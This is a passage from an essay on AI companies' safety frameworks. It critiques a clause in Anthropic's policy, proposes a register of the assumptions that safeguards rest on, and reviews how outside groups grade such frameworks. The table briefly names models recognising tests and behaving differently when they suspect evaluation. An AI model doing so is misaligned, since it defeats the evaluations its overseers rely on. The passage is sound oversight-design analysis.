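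The clause seems to assume that greater danger arrives with a new model. It handles gradual improvement well because it compares each internal model with those Anthropic has analysed in public. If three unpublished models in a row each posed 20 per cent more risk than the last, the third would be about 73 per cent above the public baseline (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). It is less clear what happens if Anthropic runs ten times as many copies of a model it has already analysed, or stops requiring a person to approve the model's actions. Either change could prompt a review of the old analysis.

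**Thirty days is soon enough.** In the policy's example of normal progress, effective compute grows by about 20 per cent in 30 days, and at the doubled pace it grows by about 43 per cent. A published analysis would be somewhat out of date but still useful to a legislator or researcher. It would do much less to prevent an incident, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to restrict the model while it writes the analysis, but the company could add temporary controls on the day of the determination.

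**Readers need a way to tell whether the analysis is right.** GovAI objects that Anthropic's risk reports rely largely on self-reporting. That objection applies even more strongly to analyses published between those reports, because the policy requires outside review of some risk reports but not of these analyses. Anthropic could show the analyses to the METR staff who already work with its internal systems.

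A stronger promise might read as follows:

> Within 14 days of a model gaining tools and network access, a named officer will record whether it poses significantly greater catastrophic risk of any kind than the models we have analysed publicly. If the answer is yes or unclear, we will add temporary controls that day, tell our outside reviewers within three days, and publish an analysis within 30 days. We will repeat the assessment if the model's tools, users or scale of use change significantly.

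This would create more work, because Anthropic trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. The company could reduce this work by letting one decision cover a group of similar models. But the officer would have to explain why the models were similar. Otherwise, the grouping could become another way to avoid a determination.

### A register of premises

Companies usually keep a risk register that lists possible disasters with their likelihood, impact, owner and planned response. A register of premises would list the assumptions their safeguards depend on. Britain's planners had a new infectious disease on their list, but no entry for the assumption that contact tracing would contain it.

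The short version below covers the five premises that AI frameworks share. Its numbers are suggestions, which a company would need to adjust after trying them.

| Premise | What could make it false within two years | Signpost | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The index moves with the danger | Longer reasoning, better tools or distillation | A model below a threshold outperforms one above it on realistic dangerous tasks | Head of evaluations | Stop using that index to clear models until staff explain the result |
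| Someone can read the index in time | Tests saturate, or models recognise them | Two successive models score above 90 per cent, or a model behaves differently when it suspects a test | Outside evaluator | Treat new models as above the threshold until a better test is ready |
| The index covers every place where harm can arise | New hosts, contractors or test environments | More than 1 per cent of the text that models process comes from an unlisted route | Head of security | Add safeguards to the route within 24 hours or close it |
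| Danger sits in one model and grows more slowly than reviews come round | Faster AI research, or many agents working together | Three months bring as much progress as six used to | Officer responsible for the framework | Halve the time between reports and test groups of agents |
| The company is free and willing to act | Pressure from rivals, investors or a government | Somebody proposes loosening a threshold that a current model is close to, or an official asks for the removal of a safeguard | Independent board member | Tell outside reviewers within three days and keep the old rule for existing models |

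Most of these responses are hedges, which limit the damage after a premise starts to fail. A company can also shape events, for example by building harder tests before the old ones saturate or by agreeing with a government on how they would settle a dispute about safeguards.

Who owns a signpost matters most when the response would be disruptive. A product manager with a launch next week has a strong reason to decide that the signpost is ambiguous. An outside evaluator or independent board member has less to lose, but needs access to the evidence and the right to start the response without asking the product manager.

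### Do outside graders look for failed premises?

The main comparisons of safety frameworks do little to identify missing scenarios, at least in their 2025 editions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* catalogues what the frameworks contain without grading them. A framework could contain every element listed and still depend on a false assumption.

SaferAI comes closer, because its ratings give companies credit for modelling how harm could arise and for searching for unknown risks, including through open-ended red-teaming. Such a search could turn up a broken premise. But SaferAI mainly assesses whether a company has a good process for finding and managing dangers, and doesn't examine each trigger to find when it would fail to fire.

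The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. The grades cover safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and several other areas. An expert could mark a company down for relying on a bad assumption, but the institute doesn't systematically ask companies to list their assumptions for the index.

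Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Under its policy, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it should catch a late report but would probably miss a trigger that no longer works. The external reviewers of its risk reports are better placed to notice such a trigger because they must assess the strength of the company's reasoning.

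Graders could also check whether, for each trigger, the company has published a condition under which it would fail and named someone to watch for that condition. A careful reader could do this in an afternoon. Companies might respond by listing trivial conditions, so graders would also have to judge whether any of them would take substantial effort to fix.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

A group can keep thinking of assumptions indefinitely. Dewar and colleagues thought 2,000 would clearly be too many, and suggested ranking them by importance multiplied by the probability of failure. But people are bad at estimating that probability. For example, the Soviet threat in Europe did disappear, though this had once seemed unlikely enough to drop from the Army's list. Dewar and colleagues therefore wanted leaders to approve any cuts, so that planners could not quietly discard an awkward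 possibility. A company should also keep the discarded items and review them after a surprise.

More signposts also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company has 20, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm every three months. The company should expect four false alarms a year (20 × 0.05 × 4). If one premise fails each year and its signpost has an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, only about one alarm in six will be real (0.8 / 4.8). If every alarm stopped a training run, staff would soon learn to ignore them. The company could instead investigate each alarm quickly and stop the run only if staff confirm the alarm or cannot explain it within a few days. If a model may already be attacking other computers, the company should pause it first and investigate afterwards.

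Some scenarios are unsafe to publish because they would show an attacker where to look. Publication can also help a company under scrutiny look better than it is. A paper from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), at the London School of Economics, supports more use of reverse stress tests but warns that banks' strategic behaviour can make too much disclosure harmful. An AI company could publish each scenario's premise, the owner's role and the deadline for a response, while keeping attack details private. An outside reviewer would still need the full version.

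A register can also become a formality. The Basel Committee found that before the financial crisis, some banks left stress tests to the risk department as a mechanical exercise, and the people running the business often didn't believe the results. Another Systemic Risk Centre paper warns that stress tests may now serve as an implicit certificate that a bank is safe. A register of premises could give an AI company the same false comfort, especially if its staff only update the dates every six months.

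A company could test for this by setting off one signpost each year without warning and timing the owner's response. After every real incident, it could also check whether the register listed the premise that failed. If it didn't, the company needs a better way to find premises. If it did and nobody acted, the problem lies with the owner or the response. If several companies did this for a few years, they could compare incidents with and without the method, which would give later planners better evidence than RAND had.
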